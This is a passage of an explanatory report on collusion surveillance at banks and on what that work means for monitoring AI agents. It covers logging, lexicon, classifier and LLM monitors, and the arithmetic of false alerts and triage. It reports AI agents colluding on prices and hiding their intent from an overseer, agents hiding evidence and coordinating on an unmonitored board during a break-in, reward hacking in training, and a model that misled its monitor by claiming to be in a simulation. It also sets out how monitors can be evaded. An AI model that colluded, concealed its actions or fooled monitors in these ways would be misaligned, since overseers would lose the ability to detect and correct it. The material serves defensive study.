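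The FCA also warned that a high count may reflect good detection and that a low one does not prove good controls. It relied on the banks' own numbers and did not inspect personal phones, so the counts will mostly include people who owned up or were careless. Two traders who discussed the fix only on private phones, and never mentioned it at work, might not appear in any figures. The review does show that most of these banks were still finding business talk on unrecorded channels after years of large fines, and that senior people were often responsible. A surveillance team that finds nothing in its archive may therefore be missing conversations that were never recorded.

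### What to log for AI agents

Unlike a trader with a private phone, an AI agent can act only through the program that runs it, so its operator can in principle record everything that goes into and comes out of the model. In practice, this depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only query one database and message two other agents has few ways to communicate unseen. But if it can browse the web or run code, it could leave text on an outside site for another agent to find, and a poorly designed log might show only that it opened a connection.

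Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, argue that developers should build in this record-keeping from the start. They would log agents' messages and prompts, their actions, and every time they read from or write to shared memory. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, also suggests tracking the version of the model. With a few practical additions, the list looks like this:

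| What to log | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Messages, with the sender, every recipient and the route | Which agents could have received the information |
| The full prompt and the model's full output | What the model had in its input when it acted |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | What the agent did, such as the size and price of an order |
| Reads and writes of shared memory and files, with their contents at that moment | Whether information passed without a message |
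| Timestamps from a common clock | Whether the information arrived before the trade |
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Whether behaviour changed after an update, and how to rerun the case |

Recording messages alone is not enough, as a hypothetical case shows. A bank runs one agent that takes clients' orders for the fix and another that trades with the bank's own money. The trading agent is not supposed to see client orders, but both agents can open the same folder. At 3:40pm the order agent saves a note there that a client will sell £200 million at 4:00pm. The trading agent opens the note at 3:44pm and sells pounds at 3:46pm.

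The chat log for those six minutes is empty. A log of saved files would show the note but not which agent read it. If the system also logs reads, a reviewer can trace the information to the trading agent, and the saved prompt will confirm that the text reached the model before the sale.

The reviewer can then run the agent again from the same prompt without the note and see whether it still sells, which is impossible with a human trader. Idowu and colleagues include such replays among the audits they propose. Because models' output is usually partly random, the reviewer would need many reruns using the same model version and settings. The test is no longer possible if the model's supplier has withdrawn that version, so the log should contain the original outputs as well as the material needed to reproduce them.

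Shared files are one of several routes that a chat log would miss. Search terms, file names and the comment field of an order can all carry text that another agent later reads. Agents whose messages are restricted might also coordinate through the timing or sequence of their actions, which would be their equivalent of channel hopping. The record of actions might then be complete and still contain no words to search. Idowu and colleagues raise this as a risk for designers to plan for. Their paper surveys possible safeguards, so it gives little idea of how readily agents would change channels in practice.

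Operators also need to keep the log where agents cannot alter it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hid evidence of their actions, and an agent with permission to edit its own history could do the same inside a bank. Letting agents read their logs is less risky, but they could learn what the monitor looks for and avoid it.

### Whether an agent's messages count as records

In the United States, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said as of July whether a prompt to an AI model, or the model's answer, is a record that firms must keep under the existing rules, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026). The question is unsettled because a prompt has something in common with both an internet search, which regulators have not traditionally treated as a record, and a message between colleagues, which firms must keep. Legal advisers are telling firms to keep prompts and outputs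 anyway.

A message from one agent to another seems closer to a message between colleagues, since it can pass on a client's order or an instruction to trade. But no employee wrote it, and possibly none will read it. The safest course for a bank is to keep such messages.

FINRA says its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, it suggests that monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes this as much more specific than the previous year's advice. FINRA also warns that complicated, multi-step tasks can make an agent's results hard to trace, and it advises firms to consider how they will track agents' actions and decisions. All of this is advice, so it leaves firms free to decide how much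 to log.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed a change that would make good records more important. A qualified senior employee must now approve many communications with retail customers before the firm uses them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) would let firms decide which communications need that approval, partly because AI can produce so many so quickly. Firms would remain responsible for the content whether a person or a model wrote it, and those that stopped checking everything in advance would have to monitor communications afterwards. The proposal concerns messages to the public, so it would not settle how firms should handle messages between agents.

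In Britain, the FCA has said it will rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves how SYSC 10A applies when an agent arranges a deal. One of the FCA's reports on future risks considers autonomous agents that collude, either because someone directs them to or because the behaviour emerges as they interact. Writing about that report, A-Team Insight observes that current surveillance assumes identifiable people whose messages and intentions an investigator can examine.

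### The cost of complete logs

A log detailed enough to reconstruct the case of the shared folder would contain the client's order and probably the client's name. Across a bank, such logs would bring together client orders, the bank's own positions and confidential takeover plans. Banks normally separate these with information barriers, which are rules or technical limits that keep confidential information from people or agents who could misuse it. Any person or AI monitor able to search all the logs could see past every barrier.

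American privacy rules add to the burden. Under the SEC's amended Regulation S-P, firms must tell customers within 30 days of discovering that someone has accessed their personal data without permission, even if the breach happened at a supplier. Larger firms had to comply by December 2025 and smaller ones by June 2026. Saurack thinks the duty to protect customer data may extend to AI suppliers whose tools use it. If such a supplier also stores a bank's prompts, customers' details can leak from its servers too.

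Deleting logs early would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also destroy evidence, as the LIBOR dates show. A bank could instead divide the log in two. Most reviewers would see only times, the names of agents and a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Matching fingerprints would show that two agents had handled the same note without revealing what it said. A reviewer who wanted to read the note would have to give a reason, which the system would record. This would protect clients from curious staff, but a program that searches for suspicious wording would still need access to the full log.

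Sheer volume is another difficulty, and Idowu and colleagues expect full records of large groups of agents to overwhelm traditional auditing.

They also point to limits on access when different organisations control the agents. The currency traders' chat rooms partly avoided this problem, because a bank with a trader in the room could archive the whole conversation, including rivals' messages. With agents, each firm would have the messages its own agent sent and received, but the prompts, memory and tool calls that explain the other agent's behaviour would be on the other firm's systems. Firms could agree to give each message an identifier that appears in both logs, so that a regulator with the power to demand both could match them. An exchange or messaging platform could also keep a copy of everything that passes between the firms, although it would not see either agent's prompt.

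## Choosing what to flag

A bank records far more messages than its staff can read, so software selects a small share for people to review. RBS had some chat monitoring in 2010 and still missed the collusion, so this selection can fail even when the record is complete.

### From message to alert

Products differ in detail, but a message typically goes through six steps.

1. *Ingestion.* The software collects the message with its sender, recipients and time, and converts it to a common format. It also has to match a trader's chat name to the same person's email address and phone line.
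2. *Cleaning.* It removes duplicates, because an email to ten colleagues may arrive many times and each reply may repeat the whole thread. It also removes legal disclaimers. Otherwise a footer containing the word "confidential" could make every email look like a request for secrecy.
3. *Detection.* A lexicon or a model looks for signs of misconduct.
4. *Scoring.* The software combines the signs into a number. A phrase about secrecy might add 40 points, a recipient at a rival bank 20, and a time close to the fix another 20.
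5. *Threshold.* If the bank sets the threshold at 70, that message becomes an alert with 80 points. The same phrase sent to a colleague at breakfast scores 40 and does not.
6. *Queue.* The alert joins a list for a reviewer, usually with the surrounding conversation.

Lowering the threshold flags more real cases and more innocent messages. Errors in the first two steps are harder to notice because they produce no alert. They are also common, according to *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) by 1LoD, a company that runs a network for heads of surveillance. About 71% of firms named scattered, unstandardised or poor-quality data as the biggest obstacle to effective surveillance.

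### What the software looks for

Five common signs of collusion appear below. The quotations about secrecy and the three-month rate come from the Barclays LIBOR case, and the other examples are invented.

| Sign | Suspicious example | Innocent lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Request for secrecy | "If you breathe a word of this I'm not telling you anything else" | Planning a surprise party |
| Move to another channel | "Ring my other phone" | A trader leaving for the airport |
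| Sharing client orders | Telling a rival that a client will sell at the fix | Passing an order to the colleague who will carry it out |
| Talk of influencing a price | "We need a really low 3m fix" | An economist hoping for lower interest rates |
| Boasting or thanks afterwards | "Nice work at four" | Praise for a good presentation |

Some products also examine tone and emojis. Banks are now using the same tools to look for a wider range of conduct. In the 1LoD survey, 89% of firms searched messages for signs of a bad workplace culture, up from 59% in 2024. One reason is that the FCA now treats bullying and harassment as relevant to whether someone is fit to work in finance. In 2024 many heads of surveillance had opposed such searches, partly because they expected more false alerts.

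### One chat read in three ways

A lexicon search looks for listed words and phrases. A classifier learns from old messages that people have labelled suspicious or innocent, and gives each new message a score between 0 and 1. A large language model takes a whole conversation and written instructions, such as "flag any sharing of client orders with another bank", and produces a verdict with a reason.

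Suppose Anna and Ben trade pounds at different banks. At 3:31pm Anna writes "decent seller at 4 here, you?" and Ben answers "same way, 150 odd", meaning his clients are selling about £150 million. Anna replies "ok ill keep out of your way til then", and Ben tells her to ring his other phone. She adds, "keep this between us but we're getting Raj a cake friday". At 4:02pm Ben writes "lovely. pints on you".

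The results below are invented too, but they are typical of how each method works.

| Part of the chat | Lexicon | Classifier (alerts at 0.70) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing orders | No alert | 0.81: alert | Flags shared client orders |
| Keeping out of the way | No alert | 0.22 | Flags a possible agreement on timing |
| The other phone | Alert | 0.58 | Flags a move off the record |
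| Raj's cake | Alert on "keep this between us" | 0.66 | Ignores it |
| The pints | No alert | 0.12 | Notes possible thanks for the result |

The lexicon performs better than it appears to in the table. A reviewer who opens the alert about the phone will see the rest of the conversation, so one hit may be enough. If Ben had not mentioned the phone, though, the only alert would have been about a cake. Lexicons are cheap, and anyone can see which phrase caused an alert, but somebody has to think of each phrase beforehand, along with its misspellings and its equivalents in other languages.

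The classifier detects the order-sharing because it resembles earlier examples, even though it contains none of the listed phrases. It scores each message separately here, so "keep out of your way" looks harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would flag both the phone message and the cake message. Classifiers need many labelled examples, and a bank may have very few confirmed cases of collusion to train on.

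The language model can use the earlier messages to interpret the later ones, but it can also read too much into them. Anna may just mean to be polite, or she may mean that she will deal with someone else to avoid disturbing the market, and a model can write a persuasive explanation for either reading. Banks also find these models hard to test, because the same message can produce different answers. In the 1LoD survey, 37% of firms named validating complex language models among their biggest difficulties in managing the risks of surveillance models.

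Languages cause trouble for all three. One bank told 1LoD that its first attempt at monitoring Hindi failed on messages typed with English keyboards. Others had difficulty when people switched languages mid-conversation.

Public, independent comparisons of the three methods on real bank messages are scarce, probably because banks cannot easily share their traders' conversations. Most performance claims therefore come from sellers. Global Relay's *State of AI in Surveillance Report 2025* (2025) quotes one of the company's vice-presidents as claiming that large language models "don't produce false positives". The experiments on AI agents described below contradict this. In the same report, a compliance officer at the brokerage StoneX more sensibly asks to see a full month of messages, with what the AI caught alongside what the lexicons caught.

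### What banks and regulators use

Word lists are still the main tool at many banks. In the 1LoD survey, 52% of firms used more than 1,000 lexicons (probably meaning separate search terms or rules), but 37% used fewer than 250, up from 23% in 2024. About three-quarters of firms bought software from outside vendors to monitor written messages.

Only 8% of firms had AI fully built into their monitoring of written messages, while another 70% were testing or installing it. 26% said their software had AI features for this, so some firms seem to have features they do not yet rely on. Generative assistants for analysts were rarer, at 7%. These figures are rough, since nearly all the survey's percentages fit a sample of about 27 firms, which would make 8% two firms. A software vendor also co-sponsored this edition.

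Earlier surveys also found more interest than use. Global Relay reported in 2024 that 57% of financial firms did not plan to bring AI into compliance that year. By January 2025, the share reluctant to adopt it had fallen to 38%. *Communications Surveillance Benchmarking Report* (Parry, Lappage and Jellil, 2025) drew on 43 institutions and listed alerts from large language models among the established and emerging uses of AI. The report was written with NICE Actimize, which also sells surveillance software.

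In the 1LoD survey, 93% of banks said they were confident or very confident that their surveillance could detect future market abuse. Their confidence is weak evidence of recall, since a bank can't easily count the cases it missed.

Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that regulators are also using AI to monitor communications and financial exposures. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has proposed using AI agents for a different purpose, to help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence. *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a draft speech in which Rathi left difficult judgements to human specialists.

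### Which signs carry over to AI agents

Sharing client orders and agreeing prices are as suspicious in AI agents as in traders. An agent that gives one client's order to an agent working for someone else has leaked it, however it words the message. AI agents also propose price agreements in plain English. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. They told the sellers to maximise profit and let them message one another, but did not suggest colluding. One seller, whose prompt included a demand from its chief executive for healthy margins, wrote to the others: "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now".

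Moves to another channel are also still worth flagging. According to *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had found an unmonitored message board during a test that was supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and around 700 of those agents joined the attack. A search for "ring my other phone" would be useless here. The equivalent alert would flag a connection to any unrecorded site or file where agents could leave messages.

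Requests for secrecy are a less dependable signal because traders make them for fear of being overheard, and an agent may have no reason to make them unless its prompt supplies one. Agrawal and colleagues supplied one by telling some seller agents that a monitor was reading their messages. One seller then planned to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Its message only wished the others luck and asked whether anyone had seen strong interest from buyers. The revealing words were in the plan, which a monitor with access only to messages would miss.

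Boasting depends even more on human habits, since traders boast to impress their friends. Yet one of the simulated sellers wrote something similar: "seller unity has successfully maintained high ask prices". This was in a reflection that the program required every seller to write each round. A developer who removed that requirement would probably lose the evidence too.

Monitors of AI agents may also need to flag advice to outsiders that happens to benefit the adviser, a category that traders' lexicons lack. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told some agents in a group to work together secretly while the group shared out software tasks. On a private channel, one of these agents suggested steering the rest of the group towards less desirable tasks "without drawing attention to our strategy". The advice the rest of the group received sounded helpful, so a monitor would need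 to see both channels to recognise it as part of a plan.

### Language models as monitors of other agents

Agrawal and colleagues tested a monitor that could punish sellers. An "overseer" model read all the sellers' messages each round and rated them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). A single 4 brought a permanent warning and limited every later message to five characters. The average prices below are from ten market sessions per condition.

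| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Messages allowed, no overseer | $90.52 |
| Overseer | $86.24 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Pressure and overseer | $96.16 |

The overseer was associated with lower prices, but the experiment does not show how much its reading of the messages contributed. The sellers knew about the overseer from the start, and the limit on messages made coordination harder even for sellers who ignored the warning. Some sellers kept signaling with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. When the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the overseer made almost no difference.

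The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate how much coordination each seller's private reasoning showed. They repeated 500 of these ratings ten times each, and the results agreed almost perfectly. The ratings were therefore consistent but not necessarily right, because a model that misunderstood the same phrase every time would also give consistent ratings.

False alarms are a serious problem in this market. Denamganaï ran a smaller version of it under five conditions, four of which included some form of collusion. A monitor that read one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. Another that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had told the sellers to collude. Some of those nine alerts may have been correct, because Agrawal and colleagues had found that sellers try to coordinate even without instructions. Researchers usually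 label a case innocent because they did not ask for collusion, even though agents can start colluding on their own.

A narrower definition of agreement could prevent some mistakes. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a model to judge whether two agents have agreed to approve each other's work. The model counts an agreement only if one agent makes a promise in response to the other's promise, or if one proposes a shared rule and the other explicitly accepts it. Two unrelated promises do not count. Applied to prices, this definition would flag two sellers if one offered to stay at $95 provided the other did and the other accepted, but not if they independently announced that they were staying at $95.

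A monitor also needs testing on innocent behaviour that resembles collusion. Examples in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) include agents that coordinate honestly in private, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and agents that openly state a preference. A lexicon is particularly likely to flag a refusal by mistake, because an agent declining to fix a price will probably mention price fixing. Whoever runs the test must also decide whether a failed attempt counts as collusion.

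Nakamura and colleagues compared a judge's ratings of agents' messages with what the agents did. They ran 19 models in cooperative tasks, with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. Separately, the researchers compared how close the two agents came to the best results available to them with how close the rest of the group came to theirs.

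With no instruction to collude, the private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models, but raised the judge's score by a full point or more in only two. This difference does not show that the judge missed a lot of hidden collusion, because random variation alone would produce an increase in about half the models, and the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The judge's scores did rise reliably, by about half a point, so the private channel changed how the agents talked but had no reliable effect on what they gained.

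The researchers also compared the judge with three people, who rated 36 of the conversations. On the simple question of whether collusion had occurred, the judge's ranking was fairly close to theirs (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be identical). The correlations were lower, at 0.37 and 0.42, for more complicated questions about attempts to influence agents in other channels. The people also agreed less with one another on those questions, so simpler instructions would probably help both human and AI reviewers.

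In another experiment, agents did have instructions to collude, and a model read their private channel and reported any coordination to the whole group. Over 40 paired runs, the colluders' average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. This is the most encouraging result for plain-language monitoring, although the colluders were not using a code. Every run also contained collusion, so a monitor that reported everything it read might have done equally well.

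A monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on how much information it already has about the scheme. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested two models on a card game in which colluding agents passed information through innocent-sounding remarks. Each model judged 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Monitor | What it was given | Collusion flagged | Innocent games flagged |
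|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the scheme | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Worked examples | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the scheme | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description and worked examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

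With general instructions, the stronger model had perfect recall only because it flagged every game. It separated the two groups only after the researchers explained the scheme and showed it examples. Language models can recognise far more wordings than a lexicon, but an operator may still have to know roughly what the collusion will look like.

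## Reviewing alerts when nearly all are false

After software flags a message, a person usually has to read it and decide whether to investigate, and nearly all flagged messages turn out to be innocent. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* summarises interviews with executives at 16 banks, brokers and fund managers, who consistently put their "false positive rate" above 90%, with some as high as 99%. They were describing the false-alert share (the fraction of alerts that are false), but the false-alarm rate (the fraction of innocent messages that are flagged) can be well below 1% in the same system.

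### One day's alerts at a large bank

One bank in the survey scans about 5.5 million messages a day. Saifr's *Survey*, another account of the same interviews, reports that this produces 7,000 alerts. If 99% of them are false, 6,930 flag innocent messages and 70 deserve investigation. Dividing 6,930 by the roughly 5.5 million innocent messages gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%. The software flags very few innocent messages, but 99 reviews in 100 find nothing because suspicious messages are so rare.

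Neither figure measures how many suspicious messages the software misses. If it missed another 70 that day, its recall was 50%, but if it missed another 700, its recall was 9%. The false-alert share would be 99% in both cases, and the false-alarm rate would be almost the same.

If each alert takes five minutes to review, 7,000 alerts take about 583 hours, or a full day's work for 83 people. But 1LoD found that 80% of firms had 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing alerts from written messages, and none had more than 100. A team of 20 working seven hours each would have 72 seconds per alert. One global bank gave 1LoD a lower estimate, that a bank like itself would get 650,000 alerts a year from written messages. That is about 2,600 per working day, which would give the same team just over three minutes per alert.

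The global bank expected trade surveillance to produce only a tenth as many alerts as communications surveillance, yet firms often assign more people to trade alerts, and 11% have over 100 trade reviewers. A trade alert takes longer to review because the reviewer may have to reconstruct what was happening in the market.

A small drop in the share of alerts that are false can save a lot of work. If the bank in the example cut that share from 99% to 95% and kept all 70 real alerts, its total would fall from 7,000 to 1,400, and the work from 583 hours to 117. It would be hard for the bank to know whether it had kept all 70, though. One head of trade surveillance told 1LoD that the industry was still trying to get from 99% to 95%, and questioned the value of doing so.

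Companies that sell surveillance software paid for much of this evidence, and they benefit if existing systems look wasteful. Saifr, one such company, commissioned the 16 interviews, and a vendor also co-sponsored 1LoD's survey. But the answers come from the firms' own staff, and 93% of respondents in the 1LoD survey called false alerts a medium or high challenge. An audit by Britain's financial regulator, which does not sell software, found an even higher proportion of irrelevant results.

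### The FSA searches its own files

After the Barclays fine in 2012, the FSA's chairman asked its internal auditors whether staff had missed signs of lowballing, the submission of falsely low LIBOR rates. The auditors searched 17 million documents and emails for "IBOR", in effect a lexicon with one entry, and read each of the approximately 97,000 that matched. They kept 74 sets of communications as possible signs of lowballing, 26 of which referred to it directly.

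The team therefore read about 1,300 documents for each relevant set, although a set could contain several documents. At five minutes per document, reading all the documents would have taken one person four to five years.

The auditors searched the regulator's files, not traders' chats, so their results show what the FSA could have known but not what a similar search at a bank would have found.

The 74 sets included 30 communications from firms, 18 sets of market updates from the Bank of England and seven press articles. Many of the relevant remarks were short passages in long, widely circulated documents. The shortage of loans between banks could explain any single remark that LIBOR looked too low. But most early remarks about LIBOR's level described it as too low, and few as too high. The auditors thought this imbalance should have made staff look for another cause. They concluded that even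 the 48 indirect sets could have pointed to lowballing, "particularly when considered in aggregate".

An invented example shows how much combining weak signals can help. Suppose the chance that a bank is cheating is 1 in 1,000, and a certain kind of remark is three times as likely if the bank is cheating. One such remark raises the chance to about 0.3%, which hardly justifies an investigation. Five independent remarks raise it to about 20%. But if all five repeat the same rumour, the chance is still about 0.3%, so a reviewer who combines weak signals has to check where each came from.

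The auditors could also partly test their own recall against a list Barclays had given Parliament of 13 contacts in which it had discussed LIBOR with the FSA. Their search did not find them all. Nobody at the FSA had recorded one potentially significant conversation with the bank, and the regulator had deleted some former employees' emails six months after they left. The software also could not search inside 31,123 password-protected documents, so the auditors checked only their titles.

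### How reviewers miss real cases

Staff in the A-Team survey spent between 40% and 60% of their time on false alerts. "Very smart people are reviewing very boring output," one respondent said. Several said their highest-risk areas got too little attention as a result. A reviewer who has just closed a hundred false alerts will probably expect the next one to be false too.

The bank's statistics can hide the resulting mistakes because an alert usually counts as false once a reviewer closes it. If a reviewer closed every alert without reading it, the bank would record 100% of them as false, and the software would appear to be at fault.

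People who supervise AI agents have the same problem. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that employees who use its coding agent, Claude Code, must approve many commands before the agent runs them. The company considered this check weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because nearly all such reviews find nothing malicious, so users stop being careful. Most users had also allowed the agent to make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

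Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some correct alerts as false, so flawed tasks stayed in model training longer than they should have. The alerts came from automated monitors that check training tasks for flaws, such as ways to earn a high score by cheating. By the spring of 2026, flaws were appearing faster than Anthropic could fix them. The company suspects that imperfect control of such flaws contributed to incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems.

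Managers may also choose an alert threshold to suit the size of the team. Twenty reviewers spending five minutes on each alert can handle 1,680 a day, so a bank with 7,000 daily alerts can raise its threshold until only 1,680 remain. The other 5,320 then go unread, although nobody has decided that they are safe to ignore. Because the teams are small, 1LoD infers that banks depend heavily on filters and samples to keep the volume manageable. Better detection can add to the workload by finding more messages worth reading.

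Hurried reviewers are also likely to miss context. According to A-Team, older systems often raise an alert on a single message without considering the rest of the conversation or related trades. This can make harmless remarks look suspicious, as in Saifr's example of a chat about a baseball player "stealing bases". In the RBS case, by contrast, a reviewer who saw only the first message, about £200 million to sell, might have dismissed it as market talk without knowing that RBS then began increasing its own position.

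Some alerts never reach a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging of dangerous requests from about 50,000 outside workers. Anthropic later used an AI model to search the raw transcripts. Because an empty review queue may mean that its connection to the monitoring system has failed, a bank or developer should test that connection regularly.

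### Checks on the reviewers and what they cost

Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of messages that the software did not flag. This can uncover kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to search for, but it takes a lot of time when misconduct is rare. Reading 3,000 messages at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If the reviewers found nothing, the bank could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of its unflagged messages were suspicious, which could still mean almost 5,500 a day. Sampling messages that scored just below the alert threshold would probably find more cases per hour, but would miss anything the software scored as harmless.

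A bank can also plant fake collusive messages in the day's traffic and count how many the software flags and how many the reviewers escalate. Knowing that some messages are planted also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. The messages have to be written by people who know how traders talk, which takes up their time, and the bank needs a reliable way to withdraw the fakes before anyone reports them to a regulator. Small tests are imprecise: if reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted cases, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test also covers only schemes that its writers can imagine.

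A second reviewer can recheck closed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's decision. In the 1LoD survey, 70% of firms had staff dedicated to testing or quality assurance. Suppose the first reviewers wrongly close 14 of the 70 real alerts in the example. Rechecking a random tenth of all closed alerts would take 58 hours a day and find one or two of the 14. The bank could improve on this by focusing on alerts that had high scores or that the first reviewer closed within seconds.

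Grouping alerts by relationship is useful for detecting collusion because colluders may vary their wording but keep talking to each other. A reviewer would see one case covering several months of conversation between two traders, instead of ten alerts on different days. One remark about a client's order might be careless, but if the same pair exchanged such remarks before every large fix, that would be hard to explain as carelessness. Close friends would also accumulate alerts, so the software would have to adjust for how often people talk.

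Grouping alerts takes more work on data than time from reviewers, because it depends on matching each person's accounts across channels. Heads of surveillance told 1LoD they had not fully solved this. Nearly half the firms in the survey had not linked any of their surveillance controls, and 93% did not use analysis of traders' behaviour to filter alerts.

### The arithmetic for AI agents

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations between AI agents, ten of which are collusive. Its monitor catches 45% of collusive conversations and flags 1% of innocent ones, as one experimental detector did in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. The first column below shows what reviewers would receive. The other two columns use a stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations. The second assumes the monitor still catches 45% of collusive conversations, and the third assumes an invented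 lower rate.

| | 1% false alarms, recall 0.45 | 0.1% false alarms, recall 0.45 | 0.1% false alarms, recall 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| Real cases missed | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 8 |
| False-alert share | 99.96% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Review at five minutes each | 834 hours | 84 hours | 84 hours |

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% cuts the review work by nine-tenths, but more than 99% of alerts are still false. The last column is more realistic than the middle one because raising a detector's threshold normally makes it miss more real cases, so keeping recall at 0.45 would take a better detector. Five minutes per alert is also optimistic for agents, whose records can cover many hours of work.

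In a laboratory test where half the conversations were collusive, about 98% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. Researchers often include a large share of collusive cases in their tests because they need enough of them to measure recall. Anyone planning to use a monitor should therefore recalculate its false-alert share with a realistic base rate.

Banks' systems already operate near the stricter threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bank with 5.5 million messages would have 55,000 alerts a day instead of 7,000.

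Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. A monitor with a 0.1% rate flags an average of one in 1,000 innocent conversations, so a test on a few hundred could easily show no false alarms. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that a threshold set to guarantee a given false-alarm rate no longer did so after the researchers reworded the agents' prompts. A company may have to reset its thresholds whenever it changes its agents' instructions.

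### Using AI models to triage alerts

Triage means sorting alerts so that people read only the most serious. An AI model can gather the messages around an alert, summarise them and recommend whether to close the alert. Some vendors offer AI agents in place of first-level reviewers, and 1LoD reports that mostly mid-sized banks are adopting them. A surveillance head at a large US investment bank ruled out any outside service that triaged alerts, saying the bank would lose control over a core process.

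One firm in the A-Team survey cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by adjusting a large language model. If each alert took five minutes to review, that would save more than 73,000 hours. A-Team and Saifr don't report how many of the eliminated alerts were real cases, so this example is evidence that the firm had less work, but not that its surveillance improved.

Triage also adds a stage at which real cases can be lost. Suppose an AI model receives the 10,000 alerts from the million agent conversations, closes 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. Human reviewers then have about 500 alerts to read, which takes 42 hours instead of 834. But recall falls from 0.45 to about 0.41. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the real cases that reach them, it falls to 0.32, and about three of the ten collusive conversations would lead to an investigation.

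AI models may also make more systematic mistakes than people. Different reviewers get tired at different times, so one may catch what another missed, but a model that misinterprets a phrase may close every alert that contains it. Saifr says some firms are looking at using AI to close alerts in bulk when they match a familiar innocent pattern. Anyone who learned the pattern could write messages to fit it.

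People could check the AI's work by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it closed, and by sending planted cases through the whole process to measure how many are caught. 1LoD's report questions the value of having people check the AI's work, arguing that this only moves the bottleneck. That would be true if people had to repeat every review, but these checks don't require it.

Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code in February 2026 shows how much triage can reduce human review. An AI supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for most employees and flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another Claude model removed common false alerts, and a third tool summarised the rest. Each week, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

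Anthropic tested the supervisor on several sets of planted cases. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks and all five real transcripts that staff had altered to include harmful actions. Five transcripts are a very small sample, and a supervisor with only 70% recall would catch all five about one time in six. The company had not tested the model that removed false alerts, so the recall of the whole process was unknown. In real use, neither the supervisor nor employees found any actions that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage the company was looking for.

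OpenAI reports far fewer alerts, though its figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 10,000 a week, which is a count before filtering. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, or at most about one per 10,000 records. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. OpenAI also says its monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported. This is a useful check on recall, but an easy one to pass, because employees tend to notice the most obvious cases.

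Some searches are too large for people to do without AI triage. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company had found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the search used to select those transcripts had missed others in which the model had internet access. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. People spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 750,000 hours. The review found all four incidents again and no others as serious, which is encouraging, though four known cases are a small test of how many incidents the review would catch.

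The same investigation found that an agent can mislead the model that reviews it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, one that read the agents' reasoning missed this case because it treated the simulation claim as true. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when researchers showed them the results of the original agent's actions one at a time, without its earlier reasoning. A bank's reviewers usually need more context than an alert gives them, but for AI agents it may be safer to have one reviewer read the full record and another see only the actions and their results.

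## Detecting coded messages

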